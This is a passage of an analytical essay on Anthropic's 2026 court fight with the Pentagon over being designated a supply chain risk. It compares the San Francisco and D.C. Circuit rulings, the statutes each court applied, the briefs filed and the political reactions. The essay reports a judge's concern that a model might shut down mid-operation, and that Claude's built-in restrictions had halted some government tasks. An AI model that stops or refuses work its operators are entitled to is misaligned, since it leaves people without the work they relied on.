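Both sides accepted that the Pentagon could take its business elsewhere. The legal dispute arose because Hegseth and Trump went further. Doğa Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, suggested that the company could also have relied on *303 Creative v. Elenis*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. On this view, forcing Anthropic to train a version of Claude that would carry out mass surveillance would compel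 the company to speak. The argument would be serious if Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, but it is less persuasive against a customer that stops buying.

### Two courts

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the appeals court refused to temporarily block the designation challenged there. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military supplies during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

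Lin gave her final ruling on August 27, mostly in Anthropic's favor. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the penalties. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The company gave evidence that it can't access a model once the military has installed it, or even see what users ask. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut this. Its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued instead that the government could not trust Anthropic.

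Lin then asked where the distrust came from. In his memo, Michael had complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance" when he announced the designation. She concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, which violates the First Amendment. The government argued that if speech had been the problem, it would have stopped negotiating after Amodei's public statement. That is a fair point, but Lin thought the officials might have been willing to make a quiet deal once they had made a public example of the company. The March 4 email is even harder to reconcile with the official reason for the designation, since an official who expected sabotage would hardly be "very close" to a contract.

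The appeals court reached the opposite result four weeks later. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He relied more on the restrictions Anthropic openly builds into Claude than on secret tampering. Those restrictions had stopped government tasks more than once. A recent dispute over whether the company's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

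That overseas dispute began when an Anthropic executive, whom Michael did not name, raised a question with a military software contractor. The two courts interpreted the dispute very differently. Lin noted that nobody had tried to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he had no objection. Katsas found it concerning that the question had come up at all.

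| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Defense procurement law of 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Measures under review | Trump's ban, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one designation | The other designation, which excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
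| Anthropic's right to respond | It should have had a chance beforehand | Prompt notice and a fair chance afterwards were enough |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | The Pentagon won 2–1 |

The wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement. The 2018 law refers to "any person", which covers an American supplier much more easily than the other statute's "an adversary". It also lets an agency act first and give notice later in urgent national security cases. The measures differed too. A dispute over contract terms might explain why the Pentagon dropped a supplier, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army couldn't use Claude to do its accounts. The government's lawyers retreated from that ban, telling Lin that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges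 to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

The courts disagree, however, about Hegseth's motive, even though he made both designations on the same day, after the same negotiations. The appeals judges gave more weight to his judgment about military risk, whereas Lin wrote that national security "is not a blank check" to punish critics.

### What counts as sabotage

Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The definition covers the risk that someone will "sabotage" a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product to disrupt its use. A company that tells its customer what it will not allow does not obviously fit that definition. To uphold the exclusion, the majority had to read it broadly enough to include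 restrictions that a supplier openly builds in. Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of this reading, even though Congress's own words show that it had other threats in mind.

CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain. The worry is reasonable, because every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons. If built-in refusals can make a supplier a security risk, the defense secretary has a lot of freedom to decide which suppliers to trust. But it would be absurd for the military to have to keep using software it distrusted, which is why Leslie Eastman (2026) welcomed the decision in *Appeals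 Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, on the conservative site Legal Insurrection.

Anthropic's lawyer argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude. That would not have been enough by itself, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military. But the government's lawyers told Lin that the Pentagon did not need the designation in her case to instruct contractors not to use Claude. If so, the Pentagon probably had a milder way to protect itself, and both statutes allow a designation only when milder measures are not reasonably available.

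On October 13 Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Samuel Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought in late November that they probably would, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's decision. For now Claude is excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, while Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies buy it. The government's behavior has also been inconsistent. According to Lin, news reports in April indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy Anthropic's Mythos model.

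### Republicans and Democrats

The judges did not divide neatly by party. Lin is a Biden appointee, but Republican presidents appointed all three appeals judges, including Henderson. Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026) noted that Katsas and Rao are Trump appointees who both worked in his first administration.

Outside groups were even less partisan. Fifteen friend-of-the-court briefs in the appeal supported Anthropic. The only one supporting the Pentagon came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which is close to Trump. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute all backed Anthropic. So did Leon Panetta, a defense secretary under Obama, along with former secretaries of the armed services and retired senior officers. Rozenshtein, who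 had warned of a "unitary artificial executive", filed his own brief. The count is a poor measure of public opinion, because people who are content with a government decision seldom write briefs to defend it.

Ball, the former Trump adviser, joined the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation in a brief supporting Anthropic. In a New York Times interview, *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), he explained why he found the conflict so dangerous. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, said the Pentagon was handling the matter unprofessionally. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, accused the Pentagon of bullying.

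Few of these critics needed Trump's support. Ball had left the White House, and Tillis was not running again. House members split along party lines on an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies in this way. The president had labeled Anthropic "radical left", which gave legislators a clear party cue. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the appeals court's April order "a resounding victory", according to Fox News.

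Several Democratic senators responded with bills that would have Congress, rather than a company, set limits on military AI. In effect, they accepted part of Hegseth's principle, that public law should govern the use of weapons, but rejected his view that existing law was enough. In its March poll on the use of AI in war, Morning Consult asked about human judgment but not about whether a supplier should be able to insist on it.

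Other AI companies were quicker to agree with the Pentagon. Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms without restrictions. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own deal, which it said kept similar limits. But Lawfare found that the published ban on autonomous weapons applied only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Hegseth can rewrite that policy himself. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court, in their personal capacities.

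### A president's power or a company's

Hegseth and Amodei could each say that they were opposing unchecked power, so a voter who fears concentration of power could agree with both and still not know whom to support. Hegseth meant the power of "unelected tech executives" over the armed forces, while Amodei meant the power of a government with AI. Amodei had written in January that "bright red lines" were needed to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism".

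This dispute suggests that the president's power was the harder to check. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted, because other companies were ready to supply it. Refusing also exposed Anthropic to penalties that, by its own estimate, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 if they all took effect, and more than a hundred business customers asked whether it was safe to keep working with the company. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, but by then Lin had already blocked most of the penalties. At one hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

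Hegseth's warning about a corporate veto would be much more persuasive if one company's models became so much better than the rest that the Pentagon had no alternative. His threat to use the Defense Production Act, and the six months he allowed for replacing Claude, suggest that Anthropic already had some leverage.

The appeals ruling also complicates a safeguard that Fisher and Shulman both want, military AI that refuses unlawful orders. If a supplier trained its models to refuse such orders without the Pentagon's consent, the defense secretary could cite the refusals as a reason to exclude the supplier. Congress would probably need to require the safeguard by statute, so that it would not be a company's decision.

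One case can't show how such disputes usually go. The courts were interpreting two procurement laws, and did not rule on whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance should be legal. The country was at war, which made the appeals judges more reluctant to interfere. The people involved had also come to dislike each other. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. A company with friendlier leaders might have kept the same two bans and lost at most a contract. The dispute also doesn't show what Republicans would say if a Democratic defense secretary blacklisted Musk's xAI over its terms of use, or whether the Democrats who defended Anthropic would defend xAI.
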